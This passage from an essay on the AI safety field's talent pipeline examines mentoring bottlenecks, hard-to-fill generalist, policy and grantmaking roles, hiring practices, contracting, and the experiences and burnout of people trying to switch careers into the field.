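The best measurements of crowding come from other sciences. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, linked mentors, students and publications for about 310,000 chemists, physicists and neuroscientists. They compared people trained in the largest quarter of groups with people trained in the smallest quarter, and counted someone as surviving in academia if they supervised at least one person within 25 years. By the 1990s, the survival rate was 30 to 40% lower for people from big groups. Survivors from big groups, however, had more students and more citations a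 year than survivors from small groups.

Each person in a big group therefore had worse odds of staying, but the group could still produce more people who stayed. If the rate of staying is 40% lower, a group needs to be only about 1.7 times as large to produce the same number. That might be reasonable for a field that needs researchers quickly, though the newcomers would be the ones harmed. The comparison is loose, since many of the people whom Xing and colleagues counted as dropouts may have taken good jobs in industry, and a doctorate lasts much longer than a fellowship.

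Growing quickly also leaves a team with a smaller share of experienced people. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. If nobody leaves, two-thirds of such a team have been there for less than a year, compared with a fifth of a team that grows by 25%. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd pointed out that the leading AI companies had grown two- or threefold a year and seemed unconcerned about dilution. But bad safety research can mislead people for years, longer than a company usually takes to notice that its product has stopped working.

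### Research managers

Defenders of broad recruitment also argue that the field can get more out of the mentors it has. One way is to hire research managers, who help researchers plan projects, meet deadlines, get past obstacles and work well with their mentors. At MATS, research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week.

*The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (80,000 Hours, 2026) says research managers are hard to find, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves. It says research managers need some familiarity with the research but don't have to be great researchers, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well. The article mainly reports the views of Kidd, whose organisation employs research managers, though 80,000 Hours says other leaders in the field have told it similar things.

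Some employers are willing to hire on this basis. CBAI, which runs a research fellowship in Cambridge, Massachusetts, advertised for managers with a background in research coordination, teaching or programme management. CLR works on preventing suffering on a vast scale. Its *Open Position* describes a post whose holder is the main source of regular support for researchers without a line manager. CLR wants candidates who know enough to engage usefully with the research, but it doesn't require deep previous involvement.

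A good manager could make room for more newcomers than an extra mentor would. Suppose each mentor has 12 hours a week and spends four on each newcomer, and a manager can take over one of those four hours. Each mentor can then take four newcomers instead of three. A manager who supports five mentors therefore adds five places, while a new mentor adds three. The gain depends on how much of a mentor's work somebody else can do. A manager can notice that a newcomer has been stuck for two weeks, but may not realize that the experiment was measuring the wrong thing.

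Some teams want a manager who can handle both people and research. A commenter on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* quoted Anthropic's interpretability team, which said in 2024 that its growth was likely to be "bottlenecked on management capacity". The team was struggling to hire a manager because it wanted someone with experience in a research or engineering environment. Kidd compared finding a great people manager who also has the research background to hitting two bullseyes. He said Google separates the two jobs and MATS tries to do the same.

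### Newcomers teaching newcomers

A few years ago, a proposal for recruiting AI researchers into safety called for exponential growth, with each newcomer learning to mentor more newcomers, who would then do the same. In theory, this would quickly produce enough mentors. If everyone trained three people a year, 300 people would become more than 300,000 in five years. A critic replied that the field couldn't absorb nearly that many because it had too few mentors and too little agreement about what newcomers should work on.

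The bigger weakness is that quality can fall as each generation of researchers trains the next. If each generation passes on 80% of what a good researcher knows about choosing and judging projects, only a third is left after five generations. Newcomers also learn from their own work, so the decline might be slower, but they still need someone to tell them when they have learned the wrong lesson.

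Newcomers can do part of a supervisor's work for each other by finding bugs, explaining papers and keeping each other going. On some MATS projects, fellows meet daily without their mentor, and MATS says its alumni report that the connections they made with peers had the largest impact on them years later. Peers are less useful when they all have the same mistaken idea of what a good result looks like.

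### AI tools and the time it takes to check results

AI tools can now also provide a lot of this help. One student, who does alignment experiments alongside a job in mental health, described using them to get quick feedback, summarise the literature and refine experiments, but didn't think they replaced a mentor.

Someone has to check newcomers' results even if they work without a mentor. One newcomer suggested offering cash prizes for answers to research questions, so that people could contribute without mentoring. An experienced MATS mentor was pessimistic, saying that it takes a lot of time to verify answers and to write questions that are both important and precise enough for a prize. The mentor expected an hour of mentoring to produce more research than an hour spent setting and judging the questions.

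The same objection applies to AI tools. Suppose a mentor with 12 hours a week spends three hours guiding each newcomer and one hour checking their work, and so can take three people. If AI halves the guidance time and checking still takes an hour, the mentor has time for nearly five. But AI also helps newcomers produce more. If each of them produces three times as much work to check, the mentor has time for only two.

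AI tools therefore increase mentor capacity only if checking also takes less time, or if newcomers show their mentors less of what they produce. Checking is getting faster in some areas. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a language model can discard papers that don't answer the question. Judging whether a correct theorem is relevant to safety is harder to automate. Teichman's interviews suggest that, in late 2025 at least, juniors who used AI were giving their seniors more to correct.

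### Whether seniority carries over from another field

The defenders' strongest argument is that a call can reach people who already know how to supervise. But a professor who knows how to supervise number theorists may understand AI safety no better than the students do.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 doctoral applications to a large public university. Among applicants with similar records, those who changed subject were on average about 5% less likely to be admitted. Those who enrolled also took longer to finish, with a graduation rate at any given time about 11% lower than that of students who stayed in their subject. But they published as much and were cited as often. They were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort, which gives little support to the hope that outsiders will do unusually brilliant work,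 though it can't rule out a few exceptional researchers.

Established researchers seem to have a harder time switching fields. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work by Hill and others, who found that researchers who moved to a new community had less success in publishing and received fewer citations. Their expertise, reputation and contacts belonged to the old community. AI safety may be easier to enter because it is young and there is less to learn. Neither study measured supervision skills, which may carry over better than research skills.

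How much supervision newcomers to AI safety need probably depends on the work. A mentor in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how rational agents behave, told applicants to MATS that their suitability was roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. The mentor warned that an excellent mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. A supervisor would have to teach that judgment. Senior people from government may have an easier time, since Teichman's interviewees said that candidates for governance jobs most often lacked direct experience of government.

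Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field within weeks for a job outside research. A commenter doubted this unless the person got a lot of one-on-one mentoring. If the commenter is right, and the same is true of researchers, senior recruits who are supposed to add mentoring capacity will first take up a lot of existing mentors' time.

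That may still be worthwhile. In the illustrative example, suppose 30 senior recruits each fill one mentee place for a year and then mentor three people a year. Places for everyone else fall from 900 to 870 in the first year and rise to 990 after that, a net gain of 150 over three years. If the recruits need two years of preparation, the gain over the same period is only 30. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS was considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, so two years may be realistic.

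Some senior researchers from other fields could start supervising sooner if they shared the work with someone already in AI safety. A professor who has supervised 20 doctorates knows how to cut a project to a manageable size and how to tell when a student is in trouble, while a younger colleague from the field can judge whether the question matters. Mentors at MATS already share projects this way. A professor could do this for a few hours a week without giving up a post, so an appeal for part-time supervisors might attract people who would never answer a call to leave their field.

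## Which jobs are hard to fill, and whether the calls reach the right people

People who run AI safety organisations often complain that they can't find staff, while their applicants complain that they can't find work. One employer received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and other posts have stayed empty for months despite drawing hundreds of applicants.

Both complaints can be true because employers want several qualities that few people combine. Suppose 400 people apply to be head of operations. One in ten has run a growing organisation, one in ten knows AI safety well, and one in five has the judgement to make decisions when the director is away. If these qualities are unrelated, only one applicant in 500 has all three, and the employer has a 45% chance of finding nobody suitable. Doubling the number of applicants cuts that chance to 20%. If the employer is willing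 to teach the new hire about AI safety, about eight of the original 400 are suitable.

The first two qualities rarely occur together. Someone who has spent 15 years running companies has had little time to read about AI risk, and people who have followed the subject since university are mostly young. If only one in 50 experienced applicants knew the field, doubling the applications to 800 would still leave a nearly three in four chance that the post stayed empty.

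### What employers say they lack

For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague asked 38 people who run AI safety organisations what sort of people their organisations would hire in the coming years, how applicants could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. The leaders had most trouble finding great chiefs of staff, who take work off a chief executive's hands, and people with policy experience. They also lacked Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. The published summary gives no counts, so it is unclear how many leaders mentioned each shortage.

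Several leaders thought that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI from one course or fellowship to get a job outside technical research. 80,000 Hours first sent these results to its newsletter, which has more than 500,000 subscribers. That is a very broad audience, but the results describe the people needed specifically enough for a Mandarin speaker to see that she fits and for most other readers to see that they don't.

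One to three years may not be enough for the posts that are hardest to fill. 80,000 Hours reports in *Scaling organisations making AI go well* that employers in its own survey and in a grantmaker's survey struggled most to fill senior management and operations roles, such as chief operating officer and senior programme manager. The hiring managers BlueDot interviewed for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly wanted people who could lead work on their own and cared deeply about AI risk. BlueDot concludes that capable outsiders mainly lack knowledge of the field, though it may have an interest in that conclusion because its own free 30-hour course teaches that knowledge.

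Advertised vacancies also lean towards senior people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 posts open at eight organisations on 17 June. Of these, 46% had explicitly senior titles and 6%, about four posts, were realistic for somebody starting out. A single-day count exaggerates the senior share of hiring, because a post that takes eight months to fill is eight times as likely to be open that day as one that takes a month. But if senior posts are overrepresented for this reason, they are harder to fill.

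### The shortage of generalists

Jobs for generalists, meaning people in operations, management, communications or field-building, appear harder to fill than research jobs. In spring 2026 Kairos and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for the field, reported that research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Non-research vacancies often drew hundreds of applications, but only zero to five applicants met the core requirements. The two organisations expected about 300 people to finish non-research fellowships that year, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 in research fellowships.

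They based this on experience and on conversations with about 30 senior people, not on a count of vacancies. They were also launching the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But Kairos has first-hand experience of the problem. It had three staff in January 2026 and was trying to fill ten posts when Kairos (2026) announced that it had raised $50 million.

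The gap between 300 generalist fellows and 2,500 research fellows is weak evidence of an imbalance, because it roughly matches the existing workforce. The same organisers estimate that a few hundred people do non-research jobs today and a few thousand do research. Job adverts are a better comparison. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Weronika (2026), a field-building fellow, analysed adverts from the 80,000 Hours job board. Research skills appeared in 43% of them, and operations or management skills in 25% to 29%, depending on how one corrects for a change in the board's labels. Generalists make up only about 11% of the expected fellows.

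That supports the claim that the field trains too few generalists. But organisations struggle more to hire programme managers and others who need to understand the field than accountants or lawyers, whom they can hire from outside without any fellowship. Research is also still the most requested skill, even if research posts are easier to fill. An additional qualified researcher usually takes a post that another good candidate would have filled, while an additional qualified programme manager may fill one that would otherwise stay empty.

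The appeals to mathematicians don't reduce this shortage. They may still be justified, because Tsimerman is looking for new ideas rather than candidates for existing vacancies. But a mathematician who answers him and then applies for ordinary research jobs will face more competition than applicants for the jobs that are hard to fill.

Some people who could do the scarcer jobs don't want them. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* says field-builders are hard to hire partly because qualified people choose direct work instead. The Generator Residency tries to make field-building more attractive. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes how its first residents ran workshops, built a directory of candidates and worked as chiefs of staff at new organisations. The organisers estimated that earlier programmes led to only five to ten field-building hires a year,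 so even if only half of the 27 find such jobs, the increase will be large. They aim to place a majority within 12 months, and the first cohort finished only in August.

### Policy, security, grantmaking and leadership

The evidence on operations comes from two surveys of employers and from interviews that agree with them. There is less evidence on policy. The 38 leaders named policy experience, as did the few governance employers MATS interviewed, but nobody has published a proper survey of policy organisations. Many policy jobs also require living in Washington or Brussels, or holding a particular citizenship, so a worldwide appeal will mostly reach people who can't take them.

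The main evidence that information security jobs are hard to fill is how often employers advertise for those skills. Weronika found information security in 19% of all adverts and in 49% of those from AI companies, where it was more common than software engineering. Respondents to a 2023 survey of the field also often said it needed security experts. But adverts show only that employers want to hire, and if companies fill their security posts within weeks, there could be many adverts without a shortage.

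The evidence for a shortage of grantmakers is testimony from the people trying to hire them, though their examples are unusually specific. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, from May 2026, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote that its AI teams routinely hired fewer people than planned and had just extended a deadline because too few had applied. According to the post, a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

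The amount of money waiting to be granted may soon grow. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) estimates that philanthropists had spent a total of under $5 billion on AI safety by mid-2026, and cites a forecast that the field could receive that much every year. 80,000 Hours also says there aren't enough grantmakers, but it has a stake in that claim because it is funded largely by grants.

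The blogger Scott Alexander objected to the plea for applicants. Another grantmaker had once told him that the job needed relatively senior people, with perhaps six years' work experience. If so, he wrote, the organisation would reject thousands of very smart people who had put a lot of effort into applying. He had stopped urging friends who seemed suitable to answer such appeals. He also doubted that money was stuck, since he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives money to similar causes, hires temporary grantmakers who allocate millions within a month or two.

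The appeal's author replied that generalist posts often suited people straight out of university, and named four colleagues who had started that way, but said the teams could take only so many before they needed more experienced managers. Someone else pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. The author also said that much of the new staff's time would go into spotting gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than choosing among applications. This explains how grantmakers can be in short supply even when there is money and there are deserving organisations to fund. It doesn't fully answer Alexander's first complaint, because if supervision limits the number of juniors, an appeal for everyone to apply will disappoint most of the juniors who respond.

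Evidence of a shortage of leaders is mostly anecdotal. A few organisations are known to have searched a long time for a leader, and others may have hidden the problem by promoting a researcher who felt obliged to step in. Weronika looked at 349 adverts for leadership posts and found that 52% asked for management skills and only 9% for research skills. But many senior posts are never advertised on a job board, so these adverts may not be typical. Kidd thinks the field undervalues founders, but no incubator seems to have published figures showing that it lacks promising ones.

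### Research programmes as a credential

Christopher Clay, who traced where fellows went after their fellowships, thinks the pipeline itself produces some of these shortages. In 2025, he found more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research. Each of those three accepted at most 2% of applicants. He argues that this imbalance does harm in three ways.

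The most direct effect of the imbalance towards research fellowships is to filter out people whose talents lie elsewhere. Someone better than 94% of applicants at research may fail to get a fellowship, though the same person might be better than 99% at government work. The imbalance also affects what people try to do. Thousands apply for research fellowships because these look like the approved route, while few write to an organisation to propose other kinds of work. Finally, a research fellowship becomes a credential for jobs that involve no research.

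To illustrate the last point, Clay imagines two candidates for a senior post managing people. One did MATS, became a researcher and rose to research manager. The other took an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay thinks many employers would see the first as more committed because they have a recognised programme on their CV, even if the second had started a local AI safety group and pledged a tenth of their income.

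An experienced hiring manager replied that he would indeed choose the former researcher, but for reasons that had little to do with commitment. He could teach a researcher to manage people adequately, and had done so, but he couldn't teach the MBA graduate enough technical understanding to set priorities. Clay answered that this had changed his mind.

The reply is persuasive for somebody who manages researchers but much less so for a head of finance. The hiring manager also agreed with part of Clay's argument. He had hired at least four people who looked less committed than either candidate, and thought he might have missed two or three of them if the person reading their applications hadn't happened to recognise what made them stand out. Employers know what it takes to do well at MATS, but often can't tell what it takes to do well at an unfamiliar company or ministry.

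### Whether employers reject people they need

Others blame hiring more than training. They say employers discount experience from outside the field, expect newcomers to know its ideas and vocabulary, and prefer people they have met. If they are right, some people who could fill the hard-to-fill jobs have already answered the calls to switch, and employers have turned them down.

Two people trying to move into the field interviewed 18 experienced professionals attempting the same switch, along with seven leaders and recruiters. They recruited the professionals largely through readers of their earlier article, so people with a grievance may be overrepresented. But five people on the hiring side also described questions about values that in practice tested whether a candidate had been to the right events or knew the jargon. One professional went through eight hiring stages in eight months for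 a job managing a small team.

Several people in AI safety told a public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, that former officials were too rigid and rule-bound for the field. This is only one person's account, but employers say they can't find policy staff with that kind of experience.

Much hiring happens through personal connections. One field-builder guesses that organisations fill 30% to 50% of paid posts without an open competition, and a commenter with recruitment experience put the share at over 80% for senior posts and about 20% for junior ones. Employers told MATS that a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they trusted mattered more than interviews or publications. Such recommendations are informative, but a person with no contacts in the field can't get one just by answering a call.

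Employers have practical reasons for wanting prior knowledge of the field. 80,000 Hours explains that senior staff sometimes have to stand in for a director, and that an organisation expecting AI to transform the world within a few years will budget and hire differently from an ordinary charity. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could be trusted with such decisions. Small teams also have little time to teach, and staff who doubt the mission may be unhappy. These reasons apply much less to well-defined jobs such as running the payroll, where 80,000 Hours says the bar is usually lower.

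It calls the result a "chicken and egg" problem. Recruiters want to see good strategic decisions about AI safety, but people outside the field have few chances to make any. Unlike researchers, who can show a paper, good managers have little work that a stranger can inspect. Hiring managers say they find it easier to advance candidates who have written about AI safety online. Writing is an easy way for outsiders to show their interest, but this favours people who like writing.

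Strong CVs can also mislead. One hiring manager said each round brought at least 20 candidates who immediately looked qualified. At another organisation, people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background did very well. Work trials are fairer to outsiders than questions about jargon, if they test the work the job involves. Some employers told MATS that four-week trials would let them assess four or five times as many people as three-month fellowships do.

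Whether employers are too cautious depends on what a bad hire costs. Suppose a good head of operations is worth $20,000 a month more than their salary, and a bad one costs the organisation $100,000 in all. Over two years, hiring a candidate with a 70% chance of working out is worth about $306,000. Waiting six months for one with a 90% chance is worth about $314,000, which is slightly better, but waiting eight months is worse than hiring now. If a bad hire costs $300,000, waiting six months is much better. If only the next year matters, hiring the 70% candidate now is clearly better when a bad hire costs $100,000, and waiting six months gains nothing even when it costs $300,000. Months-long searches are therefore harder to justify at organisations that expect AI to advance very quickly.

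### Looking for people instead of calling them

An alternative to a general call is to approach suitable people individually. 80,000 Hours runs searches for employers and keeps a large database of candidates. But 80,000 Hours (2026) said in an August job advert that roughly half of the people eventually hired had never been in the database. Some of them may have heard its podcast or someone else's appeal. Still, the field's best-known career adviser had no record of them, so waiting for suitable people to come forward misses many of them.

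*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, from August 2026, recommends choosing people by their record and inviting them. Its model is Praxis, an event whose organisers used competition results to identify the most successful debaters of the past decade. The organisers gave these debaters some reading and two days of talks, then helped those who were interested apply for jobs and programmes. The paper proposes doing the same with mathematicians, physicists and communications professionals, followed by transition grants. It argues that fellowships don't suit such people because they require established professionals to leave a job for three months with no promise of another.

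A sceptical commenter thought some of this difficulty was useful because it showed who was really committed. But getting through also depends on people's circumstances. A parent with a mortgage may care as much as a recent graduate and still be unable to spend three months in Berkeley, as the commenter partly conceded. The commenter also worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt the wrong strategy. Headhunters can select only for what they measure, and skill at debating is poor evidence that someone can run an organisation.

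### Contracting instead of switching

Employers who need a skill for a few months can hire a contractor, so nobody has to change career. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that contracting and consulting were underused. The organisation sees a person's work before committing to them, and the contractor learns about the field without quitting their job. Someone who connects lobbyists with decades of experience to policy organisations reports that the lobbyists bring contacts the field lacks and can leave without hard feelings if the match is poor.

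*How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much technical skill could be hired this way. It covers 403 consultancies that offered machine-learning services and had about 3.27 million employees between them. Using keywords and language models to assess LinkedIn profiles, it estimated that 1,121 people met its definition of high-level technical research ability (80% interval: 252 to 3,165). That estimate is nearly twice the 600 technical safety staff in the 2025 count. About four-fifths of these people worked at 81 of the firms, and the method found nobody suitable at 126.

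The true number could lie well outside that range. When Schons and colleagues tested their method on profiles that people had rated by hand, it found 79% of the qualified people and wrongly flagged about 7% of the rest. Used alone on 3.27 million employees, a test with that error rate would wrongly flag about 240,000 people. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how rare the researchers assumed qualified people to be. With the assumptions they used for consultancies, the method found only nine machine-learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 staff, which they admit is implausible.

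They also approached 97 firms about a two-month engagement. At most 40 of these firms were among the 403. Twenty applied, and eight took a three-day trial, paid or free, in which they had to extend an algorithm that makes a language model forget selected material. Three firms scored above 90% and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional one, and three earned none. Prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, so two months of one person's full-time work would cost roughly $14,000 to $112,000.

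Five out of eight succeeded, but that is only about 5% of the 97. If the same share of the 403 consultancies were able and willing to do such work, that would be about 20 firms, with roughly 60 qualified researchers if each had the average number. Firms that pass a trial probably have more than the average, but the total would still be far below 1,121. Small firms often lacked spare capacity, and large ones wanted bigger contracts than a typical safety project could offer.

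AI may also make these contractors less valuable. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 30% to 40% on the same task in 2025, but newer models can do much more of this sort of work. The consultancies were strongest at running experiments that someone else had specified. Even highly competent ones wanted what Schons and colleagues call a "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the direction and define success. A funder can therefore hire more contractors within weeks, but each contract will take time from the senior people whom fellows and junior staff are already waiting to see.

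## What happens to people who try to switch

Nobody has followed a group of people from the day they heard a call to switch until they found work in AI safety or gave up, so we don't know how often people fail. The evidence consists of a few small surveys, some follow-ups by organisations with a stake in good results, and frank accounts by people who tried to switch. Many of these people spent hundreds of hours trying, and some of those who failed were clearly capable.

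### Jobs, mentors and money

In 2024 a field-builder surveyed 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, of whom 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. These figures don't give a success rate for switching, because neither group includes people who tried and then returned to other work.

Respondents rated each of 15 possible career barriers out of five. A lack of well-paid local jobs averaged 3.1 and a lack of mentorship 3.0, while difficulty getting career advice averaged only 1.75. Most of these people could get advice on entering AI safety but were short of jobs and mentors, and another general call would have brought them more competition for both.

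Financial limits scored 2.2, lower than critics of the calls might expect. The average was 2.9 among people interested in governance and 1.9 among those in technical work, but the governance group had only 13 people, so the gap could be due to chance. People who had given up entirely for lack of money were also less likely to answer.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) describes in more detail what experienced people put into switching, based on the interviews with 18 professionals whose complaints about hiring appeared in the previous section. They had 15 years of experience on average, and most reported putting hundreds of hours into applications, courses, conferences and mentoring programmes. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three won a transition grant or a paid fellowship. Seven reached a point where carrying on no longer felt sustainable,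 and five had turned to building something of their own. The interviewers didn't separate people who had found work from those still looking, so these numbers can't be used to calculate a success rate either.

Much of the effort goes into applications that fail. The interviewers calculate that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for a post, unsuccessful applicants spend 1,996 of the 2,000 hours. Even if AI writes nine in ten of the applications with no effort from the applicants, the rest still take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, nearly all of it by people who don't get the post. That time may be worthwhile if it finds an excellent head of operations, but not if the employer already knows whom it wants.

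Follow-ups of course graduates look more encouraging. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 37% of that year's participants (123 people) later worked roughly full-time on AI safety. Eighteen already did when the course began. BlueDot estimates that 20 of the other 105 would not be in the field without the course, and says it helped the remaining 85 find good opportunities sooner or do better work. On these figures, the course added about one full-time worker for every 17 participants.

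That is a respectable result for a course, and BlueDot was right not to claim all 105. But it estimated the 20 from graduates' career plans in 2022 and their answers to a 2024 survey. Some who had no plans to work in AI safety might have changed their minds after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, even without the course, while others who planned to enter the field might have failed without it.

Less is known about people who received money to switch. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* lists $6.76 million in grants to individuals from 2022 to 2024, for work on global catastrophic risks and the long-term future. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has described a few successes. Its transition grants are normally one-off. A commenter advised people to secure two or three years of funding before making a big career change, and not to rely on a funder's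 informal assurance of more, but few people who get a single grant can follow that advice.

Career advisers could in principle report what happened to their clients, but Coefficient Giving found that the organisations that applied to it for funding varied widely in how they tracked results. It still estimated that most of the careers grants it recommended would produce about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar, though it called the numbers early and uncertain. A return that large must depend heavily on assumptions about what clients would otherwise have done.

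### Loneliness and burnout

In the Australian and New Zealand survey, 14 of the 36 people who answered said they often or always felt lonely or disconnected, and another 12 sometimes did. On a second question about mental health, half answered "often" or "always". The field-builder also held 35 interviews of about an hour each, found "a tinge of sadness" in many of them, and began looking into shared offices in Sydney and Melbourne. Distance from the Bay Area and London could explain some of the loneliness, and shared offices might help.

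Spencer Greenberg's team ran a larger survey, which he discussed in an interview recorded in June 2026 with Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours. The respondents worked on animal welfare and other causes as well as AI safety. Most were between 25 and 45 and had less than ten years in their field, and between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. According to the interview transcript, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 60% felt like impostors, 59% had some experience of burnout and 56% felt guilt. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but 52% said their difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

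These percentages are rough. With 80 respondents, the burnout figure would have a margin of error of about 11 points even if the sample were representative. It probably isn't, because people who are struggling may be more willing to answer a survey about it. "Some experience" of burnout can also mean anything from a bad month to a collapse.

The figures may not be unusual for ambitious young people either. One commenter compared them with research on academics, including a *Nature* survey in which 51% of 7,600 postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The questions differed, so the comparison is loose. But moving into AI safety may add less stress for a postdoc, whose career is already stressful, than for a web designer.

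Another commenter objected that academia is stressful because it pays badly and offers little security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. The first replied that much of the work in AI safety is insecure too, with people moving from a three-month fellowship to a grant and then applying again. If competition for short-term posts causes most of the strain, each new recruit makes the strain slightly worse for everyone else. If the strain comes mainly from thinking about human extinction all day, recruits add to their own distress but not to anyone else's, and therapy or firmer limits on working hours would help more than extra jobs.

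Some evidence supports the second explanation. Therapists told Rodriguez that some people feel a kind of high when they first take these risks seriously, followed by a low-level state of emergency that doesn't go away. A senior programme manager in AI safety suspected that burnout was common even among people who worked moderate hours, because the moral stakes made it hard to stop. If they are right, that is a reason to avoid appeals based on guilt or panic, but nobody has checked whether people who respond to such appeals fare worse than other recruits.

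One participant in the 2026 Generator Residency arrived with good connections and a fairly firm plan to change their life to work on AI safety. They burned out quickly, returned to a more conventional path, and gave up some of the AI safety work they had already been doing. They already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and in the Bay Area their colleagues, housemates and social events all revolved around AI. At least for a while, they spent less time on AI safety than if they had never tried to make it their whole career.

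One writer worried about the problem had an AI model estimate how much output the field loses to poor mental health. The estimate was 6 to 7%, with a range of roughly 3 to 13%. At the 2025 headcount, 6.5% equals the work of about 70 people. This is only a guess, but if the true loss is even half that, helping existing staff stay well could be worth as much as a fair-sized recruitment campaign.

### Three people who tried

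Three people who tried to switch into AI safety had different results. A software developer in Canada gave up in 2026 after trying for about three years. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, had been trying for about six months when she wrote *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. An urban planner nearing retirement began looking for a role in 2023 and became operations director at MATS in June 2025. All three chose to tell their stories publicly, so their accounts are examples and can't show how common each outcome is.

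The developer put the most into switching. After five years of programming they were burnt out, and in 2023 they decided to become a translator of sorts between machine learning researchers and policymakers. They took a master's degree in international affairs, partly on scholarships, and were one of the strongest in their year in quantitative work. They wrote a thesis on how states can prepare for AI crises, sent a high-ranking civil servant summaries of safety research every couple of weeks, and did a government internship. They then applied for every government job related to technology policy, and to every organisation that had vacancies and a connection to the *International AI Safety Report*, but got no interviews.

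Marais risked less by keeping her commercial clients, though she says she treated her paid work like a side project. She worked on two volunteer projects, booked two career advice calls, took courses, attended a large conference in London and rebuilt her portfolio. By June she had promising leads but no contract.

The planner spent about 740 hours trying to switch by the end of 2024, equivalent to more than four months of full-time work. Only about 80 of those hours went on job applications, and far more went on courses, podcasts and conversations with about 140 people. In early 2025 he also did seven work tests, which took 27 hours and paid $1,510 in total. He had family support, a reduced workload and no deadline, and could have retired instead.

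By his own account, the planner got the job with skills he had before he started his search. During the search he gained knowledge of the field and contacts who knew his work. A programme for founders of new research organisations led to six months as the unpaid, part-time chief operating officer of a small research group and a week working from the two buildings where MATS is based. Three of the references he could offer came from work he did during the search. He had also chosen a kind of job that existed and that suited his 30 years of leadership experience.

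The developer wanted to translate between an organisation's researchers and its officials, a job that few employers had thought of creating. Before hiring them, an organisation had to accept that the two groups were misunderstanding each other. The developer also lived in Canada, where there were few suitable jobs, and had never worked in AI governance. More preparation might not have solved any of these problems. They could have found this out with little effort by applying for a few jobs before the master's degree, although the market in 2023 might not have predicted the one they faced after graduating.

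The developer and Marais both got plenty of encouragement. Doctoral students and officials told the developer they sounded "super-qualified". Marais's advisers confirmed that the field needed her skills, though she seldom saw that need on job boards, and people at the conference told her she was heading in the right direction. It is easy to encourage a stranger you don't have to hire. If an adviser can't name an employer likely to want the person, their encouragement is very little evidence that the person will find a job.

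Others described similar experiences in the comments on Marais's essay. One had watched talented people spend months learning and volunteering before leaving for other sectors, and said one of her mentors was leaving because her family needed the income. Someone in public affairs argued that if demand for generalists were really huge, they wouldn't have to do months of unpaid work to get a job, and that organisations should at least say they want highly skilled generalists.

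Ben West, a hiring manager, explained why that is difficult to put in an advert. Calling a post "senior" deters talented young people. Asking for anyone who can do the work often selects for confidence more than skill, while requiring past experience of the work excludes too many people. Asking trusted colleagues to suggest candidates works well, but limits hiring to his own circle.

None of the surveys reports how many people regretted trying. The developer doesn't expect to regret it, having enjoyed being good at something again. The developer also believes that many people need to try and fail for some to succeed, which is a reasonable view when the odds of success are low, but also a comforting one for someone who has just failed.

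### An appeal to people who had lost their jobs

On 22 May 2026 a former Google employee who builds the effective altruism community in San Francisco urged laid-off technology workers to consider AI safety in a LinkedIn post. Twenty-seven people booked calls within 24 hours. BlueDot paid to run the post as an advert for 12 days, and it was shown about 118,000 times.

By early June about 11 of the calls had taken place. Others were still to come, and some people had cancelled or not turned up. The author had expected callers who already understood the risks and needed advice on where to go next, but many needed an introduction to the field. Several with a background in policing online content thought AI safety meant preventing users from generating harmful material. The author thought five people were worth staying in touch with, and marked two of them for monthly coaching.

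The usual guides didn't help much. The author opened one during a call with a software engineer and found that it contained far too much for a newcomer. A senior product manager had similar trouble with the 80,000 Hours job board. The author concluded that newcomers can't make sense of either until they talk to someone who knows the field well. If so, a shortage of experienced people holds recruits back before they apply for anything. Even the author wasn't sure where specialists in online content would fit, and guessed policy.

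By July at least five people had applied for BlueDot courses because of the appeal. One experienced programme manager had a place on a security residency, and a candidate for an operations job had reached late-stage interviews. Two months is too short to expect many people to have found jobs, and one good hire would easily justify the time the author spent. But the author was unsure whether the project was worthwhile, and says people who missed calls wasted some of that time.

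Laid-off workers were a sensible audience in that they had no salary to give up. But someone living on savings who spends four months on AI safety applications may take longer to find any job at all, and that risk is greater for them than for Marais, who still had clients.

### When the old career is losing its value

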